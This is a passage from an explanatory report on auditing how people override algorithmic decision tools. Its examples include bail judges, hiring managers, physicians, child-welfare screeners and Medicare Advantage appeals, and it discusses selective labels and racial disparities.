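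A noise audit can also use ordinary decisions if several people judge the same items. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) examined H1 Connect, a service that recommends published research. Differences between the judges accounted for more of the variation than differences between the papers, and were considerably larger than the effects of the biases the researchers tested for. The paper argues that noise audits should be routine in high-stakes scientific evaluation, though H1 Connect does not decide what gets published or funded.

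### Reading the pattern

When nearly all reviewers override the same kind of recommendation, the auditor should first suspect the tool or the policy behind it. People who work independently are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* found 86 instances in which at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI about X-rays of children with a brittle-bone disease. The radiologists were right in 76 of them, or 88%.

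But reviewers can share a prejudice. Suppose the tool recommends lending to seasonal farm workers with good scores, and 38 of the 40 officers usually refuse them because they believe such workers don't repay. The log would look the same as if the tool had overlooked a real risk. A second reviewer from the same office would probably confirm the refusals, and a noise audit would find little noise, because it measures disagreement. *Precision in the Face of Noise* makes the general point that a psychological bias appears as noise when it varies between people and as a consistent error when they share it. To tell a shared prejudice from a faulty tool, the auditor needs evidence from outside the group, such as the repayment records of farm workers who did get loans.

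Reviewers can also share an incentive. In 2011 Kentucky made release without secured bail the default for defendants its risk assessment rated low or moderate risk. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found the median judge departed from the default about two-thirds of the time. They suggest elections are part of the reason, because voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime but may never notice a needless detention. Judges under that pressure would overrule even an accurate tool.

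Kentucky's judges also varied widely. Some granted release without secured bail to more than 70% of these defendants, and others to almost none. In Virginia, a risk assessment recommends some people for diversion from jail or prison, and individual judges diverted between about 20% and almost 70% of them. These figures compare judges across whole states, so they include differences between places as well as between judges. Stevenson and Doleac note that some Virginia judges may have wanted to be more lenient but lacked local alternatives to incarceration.

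When one reviewer's override rate stands out from the others', the most likely cause is something about that reviewer. He may be careless or prejudiced, or may have misunderstood the policy, but he may also be the only one doing the job properly. If 39 officers accept nearly every recommendation without opening the file, the one who reads the files and corrects the tool's mistakes will be the outlier. Blind second reviews can distinguish these possibilities, provided the second reviewers read the files.

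Differences in expertise also complicate comparisons between reviewers. *Learning from Disagreement*, the paper on clinical AI that treats overrides as expert preferences, gives an invented example in which experienced doctors override a recommendation for heart-failure patients 15% of the time, mid-career nurse practitioners 55% and early-career ones 80%. The paper warns that an analyst who looked only at a pooled rate of 55% would think the tool moderately faulty, even though the best-qualified reviewers accept 85% of its recommendations. It proposes giving more weight to overrides by more capable clinicians.

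Experts sometimes override AI more often than less experienced reviewers do. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. When the two differed, professors rejected the AI's diagnosis 34% of the time, compared with 16% for senior residents and 20% for junior residents. When they rejected it, professors' final diagnoses were right 42% of the time, compared with 17% for junior residents. This supports giving professors' overrides more weight than junior residents'. But even the professors were usually wrong when they overruled this tool, so an auditor who treated their decisions as correct would have blamed the AI for many of their mistakes.

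If about half the reviewers override a kind of recommendation and the rest accept it, the guidance may be unclear. *Is a score enough?* describes how this can happen with AI scores for medical images. Some radiologists may think that a score of 2 or 3 usually warrants a biopsy, while others think it does not. Without guidance, neither group is misreading the score, so their disagreement is poor evidence that the score is inaccurate.

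Reviewers may also understand the guidance but disagree with it. *Automating eligibility assessment and enrollment for sugammadex administration* examined recommendations to use a drug that reverses muscle relaxants after surgery. Senior doctors who worked without a team tended to follow the recommendation either very often or very rarely, which the paper attributes largely to individual attitudes. Full teams followed it 57% of the time, compared with 42% for doctors alone. Rewriting the instructions might have little effect on a doctor who has already decided against the recommendation.

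An even split can also reflect a difference between two groups of reviewers that the auditor has not noticed. For instance, half the officers might work in branches where the screen shows an applicant's rent payments. Sorting the reviewers by office, training and software version can reveal such differences before the auditor blames the guidance. The lender could then clarify the guidance for a random half of the officers and see whether those officers begin to agree.

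### Hiring managers who made more exceptions

Comparing reviewers is more informative when the auditor knows how their decisions turned out. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for similar low-skilled service jobs, such as data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged recruiting managers to use the ratings but let them hire whom they liked. The data on hiring with the test cover about 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

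The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired one applicant over another with a higher rating. Managers with few green applicants have fewer chances to make exceptions, so the researchers divided the count by the largest number possible in that applicant pool. Suppose five greens and five yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. Hiring the yellow ahead of the four remaining greens counts as four exceptions. Hiring two yellows ahead of all five greens would have counted as ten, so the exception rate is 40%. The average rate in the firms' data was 22%, with a standard deviation between managers of 10 percentage points.

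Hoffman and colleagues found that, among managers at the same location, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed 6–7% less time. The result held after the researchers accounted for the number of applicants, their mix of ratings and the share hired. Staying mattered to these firms because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after weeks of paid training. If managers had made exceptions only when an interview told them something useful, those who made more exceptions should have hired better people.

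The researchers also looked at applicants whom managers passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, but this estimate was imprecise. Managers might have been accepting shorter stays in exchange for better work, so the researchers checked output per hour where firms recorded it. They found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people.

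The study is good evidence that many of these exceptions were mistakes, at least when the aim was to keep workers. It does not distinguish prejudice from honest misjudgment, since both would lead managers to hire people who soon left. The firms also did not assign managers to applicants at random. The data omit job offers, so hiring a yellow applicant after all the green applicants declined would count as an exception. The pattern persisted in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where it is less likely that all the green applicants declined. Hoffman and colleagues caution that managers' judgment may be more valuable in complex jobs, and that some managers may have had useful information.

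### Judges before an election

Reviewers' behavior can also change while the tool and the cases stay much the same. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant. Shortly before competitive partisan elections, the judges facing them became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards.

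The study covers 38,953 bail hearings between November 2016 and July 2019. It compares 17 judges who were up for reelection in 2017 with 38 who were not, so that anything affecting all the judges at once would not be mistaken for an effect of the election. The two groups had similar cases. In both groups, defendants had about 9.8 prior arrests on average, and the algorithm recommended detaining 20% of them.

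Over the whole period, each group overrode 23% of recommendations. An auditor who compared only those totals would have concluded that the election made no difference, because the change was brief and mostly affected the fifth of cases in which the algorithm recommended detention. The total also combines two very different rates. Angelova and colleagues report that, overall, the 55 judges released 67% of defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

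When judges overrode the algorithm less often before an election, rates of pretrial misconduct, such as missing court or being arrested again, changed little. The researchers concluded that public scrutiny had not led judges to use the algorithm more effectively. A fall in overrides is therefore not necessarily a sign of growing trust in a good tool. Auditors should compare reviewers over the same months. The record of events that the OCC recommended to lenders should also cover pressures on reviewers, such as elections, performance reviews or a recent scandal.

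### Few published audits

Organisations seem to publish very few audits that compare their own reviewers, perhaps because the results concern identifiable staff. Even research on decision tools often leaves out how frequently users follow the advice. *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease*, a 2026 review of randomised trials, found that clinicians followed the software's advice between 17% and 74% of the time in the five studies that gave a number, and that four others reported nothing about it.

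The closest published equivalent from 2025 is an academic study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, in which Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined bail judges individually. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when overriding it. To calculate that figure, they had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

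## Judging overrides when many outcomes are never seen

Court records show whether a released defendant missed a hearing or was arrested again, but nobody can know what a detained defendant would have done if released. The judge's decision therefore determines which outcomes anyone can observe, a problem researchers usually call "selective labels."

Auditors can therefore check overrides in only one direction. When a judge releases someone whom the tool recommended detaining, the defendant's later conduct is evidence about the override. When a judge detains someone whom the tool recommended releasing, there is no later conduct to check. Lenders have the same gap in their records:

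| | Tool recommends lending | Tool recommends refusing |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer lends** | Lender sees whether the borrower repays | Lender sees whether the borrower repays (low-side override) |
| **Officer refuses** | Nobody finds out (high-side override) | Nobody finds out |

The missing outcomes make it hard to judge both the tool and the officers. Suppose a tool recommends refusing 1,000 applicants, officers lend to 100 of them anyway, and 90 of the 100 repay. The tool was wrong about 90% of those 100, but its error rate may be different for the other 900, because the officers presumably chose the applicants whose files looked strongest. If 85% of the other 900 would also have repaid, the tool was wrong about 855 of the 1,000 applicants, compared with 450 if only 40% would have repaid.

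Sometimes the missing outcomes can be observed later. Hoffman and colleagues could study some rejected job applicants because the firms hired them in a later month. Courts and lenders seldom get such data, and making extreme assumptions about the missing cases rarely helps. In their study of individual bail judges, Angelova and colleagues assumed first that no detained defendant would have offended if released, and then that all of them would have. Depending on the assumption, the share of judges who did worse than the tool ranged from 0% to 98%.

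### Estimating what detained defendants would have done

Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, two years after the working paper. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool adds up points for facts such as age and prior arrests. It recommends detaining defendants in the highest of six risk bands for new crime, about 16% of cases. Defendants who stayed in jail because they could not pay bail count as detained. Judges detained 12% of the defendants whom the tool recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining, so they overrode the tool in 18% of cases overall.

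An auditor can check the overrides in which a judge released a defendant against the tool's advice. These defendants were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be rearrested than those whom judges released in line with the advice. This gap does not show that the overrides were mistakes, because any score that predicts misconduct will produce such a gap, and a judge may knowingly accept more risk to jail fewer people.

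The researchers therefore had to separate a judge's willingness to release people from her skill at predicting who would misbehave. They compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of her defendants, they compared her with a rule that would release the 80% with the lowest risk scores. If she ranks defendants as the tool does, the people she releases will have the same misconduct rate as those released by the rule, however lenient or strict she is. If she ranks them better, the rate will be lower.

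The rule would release some people whom the judges detained, so the researchers had to estimate how these people would have behaved. They could do this because the court assigned defendants arrested at the same time and place to judges almost at random, so each judge's defendants should pose about the same average risk. If a judge had released everyone, the researchers could have observed that average directly. No judge in the city did so, but some came close, and the researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%.

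Suppose three judges release 70%, 80% and 90% of their defendants, and see misconduct rates of 14%, 16% and 18% among those they release. Misconduct rises by two points for every ten-point rise in the release rate, so a judge who released everyone should see a rate of about 20%. In other words, about 200 of every 1,000 defendants would misbehave if released. Subtracting the misconduct that each judge sees gives the amount that detention hides:

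| Release rate | Misconduct rate among those released | Number who misbehave, per 1,000 defendants | Detained defendants who would have misbehaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14% | 98 | 102 of 300 |
| 80% | 16% | 128 | 72 of 200 |
| 90% | 18% | 162 | 38 of 100 |
| 100% (estimated) | 20% | 200 | None detained |

The calculation gives the number of detained defendants who would have misbehaved, but it cannot identify them.

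To find the tool's misconduct rate at other release rates, the researchers repeated the exercise using only defendants below a given risk score. Suppose they took the 80% of defendants with the lowest scores, drew a new line through the judges' results for this group, and found that it reached 15% at full release. The tool's misconduct rate would then be 15% if it released exactly those defendants. The judge who released 80% of her defendants had a rate of 16%, one percentage point worse than the tool. She still did better than chance, because releasing 80% of defendants by lottery would produce the overall average of 20%.

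### Most judges did worse than the tool

Angelova and colleagues found that the judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the tool at the same release rates. After accounting for chance differences between judges, they estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. They also estimated that 69% did no better than a lottery, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 41% to 97%.

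If the judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have committed misconduct, compared with 15.9% of the people they did release. Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total, because more people would have been free. But the two rates imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, so the judges may often have detained the wrong people. The 9% is rough, since an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would move it by about six points.

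Judges' performance was fairly consistent over time, so it was not just luck. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. For each point by which the earlier cases suggested a judge would do worse than the tool, the judge did 0.69 points worse, on average, in the later cases.

An auditor could not have identified the skilled judges from their override rates. The researchers classed judges as low-skill if there was at least a 90% probability that they did worse than the tool, and classed the rest as high-skill. The high-skill group therefore included some judges who probably did worse than the tool. The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. In the hiring study, by contrast, managers who made more exceptions tended to hire people who left sooner.

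The groups seem to have differed in how they used information the tool lacked. The researchers built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the facts available to the tool. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their decisions, which suggests that the other facts they considered helped them, while the low-skill judges did worse than the model of theirs.

Low-skill judges reacted more strongly than high-skill judges to unrelated cases. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rate barely changed. Low-skill judges were also harsher on people without a telephone number or with an address in another state, although neither strongly predicted misconduct. In a survey summarised in NBER's *Algorithms,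 Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), lower-performing judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and higher-performing judges to drug problems and defendants' ability to pay bail.

The researchers could study this extra information because most of it was on paper. Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. Where reviewers rely on conversations that nobody records, an auditor could still measure how well they decide, but would find it harder to learn why they decide well or badly.

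### Testing the bail study's assumptions

The results depend on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judge. In the example with three judges, the last 10% of defendants might be much more dangerous than the trend suggests, making the true misconduct rate at full release 23% instead of 20%. The same mistake in estimating the tool's results would make the tool look too good and the judges too bad.

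In this city the trend did not have to be extended far, because the most lenient judges released more than 95% of all defendants, and among defendants with lower risk scores, there was usually at least one judge who released everyone. Another analysis extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and used best-case and worst-case assumptions for the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool. Allowing the trend to curve gave similar results.

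A lender would find the method harder to use, even if it assigned applications at random. If its most generous officer approved 60% of applicants, it would have to extend the trend by 40 percentage points without any data. It could instead lend to a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and see how many repaid, though it would bear the losses from those who defaulted.

The comparison also assumes that judges' only legitimate aim is to prevent misconduct. The law in this city limits bail judges to that aim, and officials tell them so. But a judge who knows that a father may miss court might still release him to keep his children out of care. If he then misses court, the study counts the release as a sign of less skill, even though the judge predicted the risk correctly and deliberately departed from the law's aim.

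Angelova and colleagues checked several versions of this objection, including that judges might care more about violent crime than missed hearings. The results were similar when they counted only missed hearings, only new crimes or only violent crimes. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. They also divided defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, and at least 74% of judges did worse in every subgroup. These checks make it less likely that different priorities explain the results, but they don't test for sympathy based on family circumstances. Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of crime because it depends partly on whom the police choose to watch.

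The method is less suitable for sentencing because judges may also aim to punish or deter, and a defendant's later conduct will not show whether the sentence achieved those aims.

### Do reviewers know something the tool does not?

The bail method needs many reviewers with comparable cases. A test devised by Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, does not, but it addresses a narrower question. It checks whether reviewers' decisions contain information about outcomes that is missing from the tool's data. The test has four steps:

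1. Pair cases whose recorded facts are identical, or nearly so.
2. Flip a coin for each pair, and swap the two decisions if it lands heads.
3. Count the wrong decisions in the altered data.
4. Repeat this many times, and see how often the altered data contain as few mistakes as the real data.

If reviewers use only the recorded facts, chance determines which person in a pair got which decision, and swapping their decisions should make little difference. If swapping almost always adds mistakes, the reviewers must be able to distinguish between people who look the same in the data the tool uses.

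Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The standard risk score for such patients uses nine facts, including blood pressure and pulse, but leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners. The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment, die within 30 days or return to hospital after being sent home.

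Of 1,000 pairs of patients with the same nine facts, only 44 were informative. In the rest, both patients got the same decision or had the same outcome, so swapping the decisions could not change the number of mistakes. In 42 of the 44, physicians had admitted the patient who turned out to need hospital care and sent the other home. This would be extremely unlikely if the physicians knew nothing beyond those nine facts.

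Yet the physicians' decisions were less accurate than a simple rule based on the score. Physicians admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% needed admission, and they made the right decision 55% of the time. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and would have caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99% for the physicians. Reviewers can therefore have useful information and still make worse decisions than the tool. A hospital that found this might add the facts its score lacks before giving physicians more freedom to override it.

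Missing outcomes were only a small problem in this study, because a specialist usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment, and the researchers could see whether patients sent home came back. An auditor could not apply the test directly to bail or lending. Only pairs in which the two people got different decisions are informative, and one person in each such pair was detained or refused a loan, so there is no outcome to observe for that person.

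### When extra information does not change the decision

A reviewer's knowledge may improve a prediction without affecting what anyone should do. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, criticise audits that treat the two as the same. They measure the value of consulting a reviewer by how much the reviewer's opinion improves the choice of action:

value of consulting the reviewer = average of (value of the best action given the reviewer's opinion − value of the tool's action given the same opinion)

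Suppose a tool estimates that a patient has a 30% chance of having a disease. A radiologist's opinion would raise that estimate to 60% in a quarter of such cases and lower it to 20% in the rest. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the hospital should treat patients whose chance is above 50%. Using the tool alone, it would treat none of these patients. With the radiologist's opinion, it would treat 25 of every 100, of whom 15 have the disease and 10 do not. That is five more correct decisions per 100 patients.

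If missing the disease is five times as bad as treating a healthy person, the hospital should treat anyone whose chance of having it is above about 17%. It would then treat all these patients whatever the radiologist thought, so the radiologist's opinion doesn't help with this decision, even though it is as informative as before.

Shah and colleagues tested the idea with five radiologists' readings of 500 chest X-rays. When the threshold for action was 50%, the readings that improved the prediction most also tended to be the most valuable for the decision. At a threshold of 83%, they looked at the 10% of cases in which a radiologist disagreed most with the model. On average, the radiologist's opinion would not have changed the best action in 97% of those cases. The researchers had to treat the majority view of the other four radiologists as the right answer, so they would have missed any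 mistake that most of those four shared.

Loan officers' time is therefore best spent on files where something they know could move the applicant across the cut-off. An officer may know a great deal about an applicant with a score of 400, but that knowledge hardly matters if nothing in the file could justify a loan.

### When the decision changes the outcome

The swapping test is harder to interpret when a reviewer's decision affects the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to college advising at Georgia State University, where a tool flagged students at risk and advisers decided how to help. The tool's past predictions were unavailable, so the study examines advisers' discretion in general and cannot identify individual overrides.

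At each meeting, advisers recorded which of 20 kinds of help they gave, such as developing a degree plan or correcting a class schedule. The researchers analysed 3,507 meetings with 424 students. They paired students with similar records, swapped the help recorded for each, and checked whether this weakened the link between the help and the students' later grades or enrolment.

Of the five kinds of help that passed the test, two were linked to better outcomes and three to worse ones. For instance, students told by advisers to correct their schedules were less likely to get high grades than similar students. The advice may have harmed them, or advisers may have noticed that they were in trouble before their records showed it.

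The five kinds made up 67% of all the help advisers recorded, so the researchers estimated that about two-thirds of advisers' actions were potentially based on expert knowledge of the student. This estimate is generous because it counts every instance of a kind of help that passed, and all five results were only just statistically significant. The researchers also matched students on facts from when they first enrolled, so an adviser who simply reacted to last term's poor grades might seem to have expert knowledge, even though a tool could easily use those grades.

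Schechtman and colleagues proved that records of facts, actions and outcomes cannot establish this kind of expertise without further assumptions, because two different processes can produce identical records. Advisers might recognise which students would benefit from a recommended schedule, or students who already planned to return might be more likely to ask for one. Either way, the log would show that students who got schedules tended to re-enrol.

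The researchers therefore read the advisers' notes as well. In one example based on a real case, a student had a medical condition that made it hard to walk long distances, and the adviser helped find classes in nearby rooms. A note like this shows that the adviser knew something missing from the student's administrative record, but not that the student's grades would have been worse without the help.

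The same ambiguity can affect medical overrides. If patients do badly after doctors override a tool and order a stronger drug, the drug may have harmed them, or the doctors may have recognised that these patients were unusually ill.

### Reversals on appeal

Reversals on appeal, like reversals of challenged loan refusals, come only from people who chose to object. Data from US health insurance show how much this can matter. Private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, which mostly cover older people, often require approval before paying for treatment. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), they denied 4.1 million requests in whole or in part that year. Only 11.5% of the denials led to an appeal, but 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

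Insurers therefore reversed about 9% of all denials. If every reversed denial was a mistake and every other denial was correct, the error rate was about 9%. If every denial that nobody appealed was also a mistake, it was about 98%. We cannot tell from the appeals where in this range the true rate lies.

Some of the reversed denials may not have been mistakes either. KFF, a health policy research organisation, points out that the original request may have lacked required documents. In that case the insurer may have been right to deny it on the evidence it had. The figures also cover all denials, whether or not software was involved.

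An auditor cannot assume that a low appeal rate raises or lowers the success rate. When few people appeal, they might have unusually strong cases and usually win, but Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate of the large insurers, at 1.6%, and the lowest success rate, at 51%. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, so its disputes may differ from other insurers'.

Insurers have since had to publish figures for 2025, and KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* collected them from the largest companies. MedCity News (2026) reported that appeals overturned 67% of challenged denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. The 67% comes from different data than the 80.7% for 2024, so the lower figure is not evidence that appeals have become less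 successful.

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group shows how people can mistake a success rate on appeal for a tool's error rate. In the *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and the estates of deceased patients accuse the company of using a tool called nH Predict to cut off payment for care after a hospital stay. AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* quotes their allegations that the tool has "a 90% error rate" and that only "roughly 0.2%" of policyholders appeal.

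The alleged figure of more than 90% is the success rate among patients who appealed, according to Medical Economics' *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*. If both alleged figures were correct, only about 180 of every 100,000 patients denied payment would have won an appeal.

UnitedHealth denies the accusations. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, notes that the court has dismissed most of the claims and has not certified the case as a class action. In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the company said that medical directors, not AI, make all coverage decisions. If so, successful appeals are evidence about the directors' judgment as well as about the tool.

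The plaintiffs also allege that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the tool's projections. If so, the company would have suppressed overrides, as managers did in Poland's employment service. Its internal records might help show whether this happened. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's Payer Issues) reports that a magistrate judge ordered the company in March 2026 to produce a wide range of documents.

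An insurer could estimate its error rate through blind second review of a random sample of unappealed cases. Suppose it has denied 10,000 requests, patients have appealed 1,000 of the denials, and 800 appeals have succeeded. Reviewers then examine 300 of the other 9,000 cases and conclude that the insurer should have approved 30. This suggests about 900 of the 9,000 denials were wrong. If the 800 reversed denials were also wrong, the total is about 1,700, or 17% of all denials, compared with 80% of appealed denials. The reviewers should see only the documents the insurer had when it made each decision, so that they do not count missing paperwork as an error of judgment.

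## Faulty tool, biased reviewers or different goals

Researchers have found likely causes for several override patterns by using evidence that override logs do not contain. Most of this work uses records shared by American courts and child-welfare agencies.

### Kentucky judges and Black defendants

In June 2011, Kentucky introduced a recommendation to release defendants with low or moderate risk scores without money bail, but judges often overrode it. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Doleac calculated that the pretrial release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, rather than four, if judges had always complied.

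Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, examined 142,089 bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, about 84% of them for white defendants. Before Kentucky began recommending leniency for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, Black and white defendants with those scores avoided money bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants were 10 percentage points more likely to avoid it, although both groups had the same recommendation. After accounting for exact score, charge, judge and county, Albright estimated that the recommendation helped an extra 17.5% of white defendants avoid money bail, but only 9.4% of Black defendants. Among high-risk defendants, who received no lenient recommendation, there was no consistent racial gap in either period.

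A fault in the score is an unlikely explanation for the gap. If the score understated the risk that Black defendants posed, judges might have been correcting it. But judges could see the same scores before the recommendation was introduced in June 2011, and they were not harsher on Black defendants with low or moderate scores until then.

This argument depends on judges having used the scores before the 2011 law, which also required judges to consider them. The Intercept (2020) reported that Kentucky was among the first states with such a rule. Albright estimated that judges were already consulting the risk levels in about 81% of cases. However, the earlier data cover only three months, because the state had changed its scoring system shortly before.

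The judges remain a possible source of the gap, but a statewide gap does not show that any one judge treated Black and white defendants differently. Suppose one judge overrides 40% of lenient recommendations and another overrides 70%, and neither considers race. The first receives lenient recommendations for 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and the second receives them for 300 of each. Together, they override 47.5% of the recommendations for white defendants and 62.5% of those for Black defendants.

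Kentucky resembles this example. In more than half of its counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30% are. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the recommendation, the racial difference in its effect shrank from eight points to about two and was no longer statistically significant. Judges' responses to the recommendation were about four points weaker for each additional 10 points in the Black share of their defendants. Most of the gap therefore came from differences between judges in different places. The remaining two points could be chance or slightly unequal treatment by individual judges.

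It is less clear why judges who saw more Black defendants responded less. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects elected judges from blame if someone they release commits a crime, and that judges may expect less protection in racially mixed places. Race would then still matter through the public reaction judges feared, and white defendants in those courts would suffer too. But the link lost statistical significance when Albright controlled for whether a county was rural, so some other difference between urban and rural courts may be responsible.

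The finding has also changed between versions of the research. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, Albright's 2019 paper attributed the racial gap to both causes: judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants. The abstract and introduction of the latest version, Albright (2025), focus on the recommendation's overall effect and do not mention the gap.

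An auditor who looked only at the statewide figures might send every judge on a course about treating defendants alike. If the later analysis is right, the course would do little to narrow the gap, because most of the gap comes from courts that resist the recommendation for all defendants.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which predicts whether the county will remove a child from home and whether someone will report the child again. Each prediction is a score from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest score for any child in the report. If a child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool adds a "mandatory" flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

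Later, the county discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the tool's inputs. Most of the scores workers saw were right or nearly right, but some were too low or too high. The county recalculated the scores, so researchers could compare the scores workers saw with the ones the tool should have shown.

The only score in an override log would have been the one on the screen. The log would have shown workers investigating families with low scores, and an auditor might have thought the workers were overcautious.

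Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues first used the fault to study overrides in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) and later extended the analysis. Fogliato and colleagues examined 10,946 reports from the tool's first 17 months and a similar number from before it. Workers clearly paid attention to the tool. After it was introduced, the share of families investigated rose from 65% to 77% among those whose recalculated scores warranted a flag, and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest.

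The main test compared families with the same recalculated score. The odds of an investigation were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct. If workers had simply followed the screen, they would have investigated fewer of the families whose displayed scores were too low. Workers also investigated families who should have had a flag about as often when the flag was missing as when it appeared.

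The results were less reassuring when the tool's scores were too high. The tool wrongly flagged 41 reports, and workers investigated these more often than similar unflagged reports. The researchers saw a hint of automation bias in this, though 41 reports are too few to be sure. Workers may find it easier to investigate a family the tool underrates than to dismiss one it flags, because only the dismissal needs a supervisor's approval.

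It is hard to tell whether workers could recognise a bad score, because the fault did not affect families at random. Among families that workers investigated, the odds that the county provided services or reopened an old case were nearly three times as high if the displayed score had been too low. These families seem to have been in more trouble than even their recalculated scores indicated, so workers may have reacted to something alarming in the call without suspecting the score. Nobody could reproduce the fault afterwards to check.

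The study is therefore good evidence that workers did not follow the tool blindly, and weaker evidence that they could tell wrong scores from right ones. They may have done better because they could still look up the correct records in the county's data system, and because many had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. Staff who had only worked with the score might do worse.

### Did the workers correct the tool's racial gap?

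In a well-known study of the same county, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child whom the tool rated high-risk. The tool alone would have led to investigations of 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Workers' decisions led to investigations of 62% and 53%, a gap of nine points.

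In April 2022 the county told the researchers that it used different data and different rules for excluding cases, partly because the original records sometimes confused one child with another. The corrected data covered 35,697 children instead of 51,750. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated every calculation:

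| | Racial gap, tool alone | Racial gap, workers with tool | Correct decisions, tool alone | Correct decisions, workers with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 20 points | 9 points | 51.0% | 46.5% |
| Corrected data | 17.9 points | 7.1 points | 48.4% | 50.4% |

The finding about the gap held, but the comparison of accuracy reversed. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their analysis can show whether the tool or the workers were more accurate.

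A smaller gap does not by itself mean better decisions. Suppose a tool recommends that a county investigate 68% of Black children and 50% of white children, but workers ignore it for half of the children in each group and toss a coin instead. They will investigate 59% of Black children and 50% of white children, which cuts the gap from 18 points to nine, even though a coin toss carries no information about which children are in danger. To show that workers corrected the tool, an auditor would need to know that the Black children they chose not to investigate were safer than the tool predicted.

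The accuracy figures cannot settle this, even with perfect data. They measure decisions against the outcomes that the tool predicts, and an investigation can itself lead to one of those outcomes, a child's removal from home. Workers also told the researchers that they thought different outcomes mattered. Stapleton and colleagues compare judging workers by these figures to scoring players at a game they are not playing.

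Workers also investigated fewer children overall than the tool alone would have, which could narrow the gap even if they ignored race. Fogliato and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the total number of investigations constant. The tool alone would then have selected 66% of reports involving a Black child and 51% of other reports, a gap of 15 percentage points. Workers selected 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points.

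But the gap in the workers' own decisions hardly changed after the tool was introduced, going from 7.8 points to 7.1 on the corrected data. Fogliato and colleagues, who counted reports instead of children, found a nine-point gap in both periods. They also found that, for reports with the same score and similar allegations, the odds of an investigation were about 50% higher if the report involved a Black child. They saw no sign that workers followed the tool more closely for one race than for the other.

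The workers therefore seem to have brought a racial disparity of their own. Their final decisions were still less unequal than the tool's because Black children tended to have higher scores and the workers relied on the score only partly. The data do not show that the workers were correcting a biased tool.

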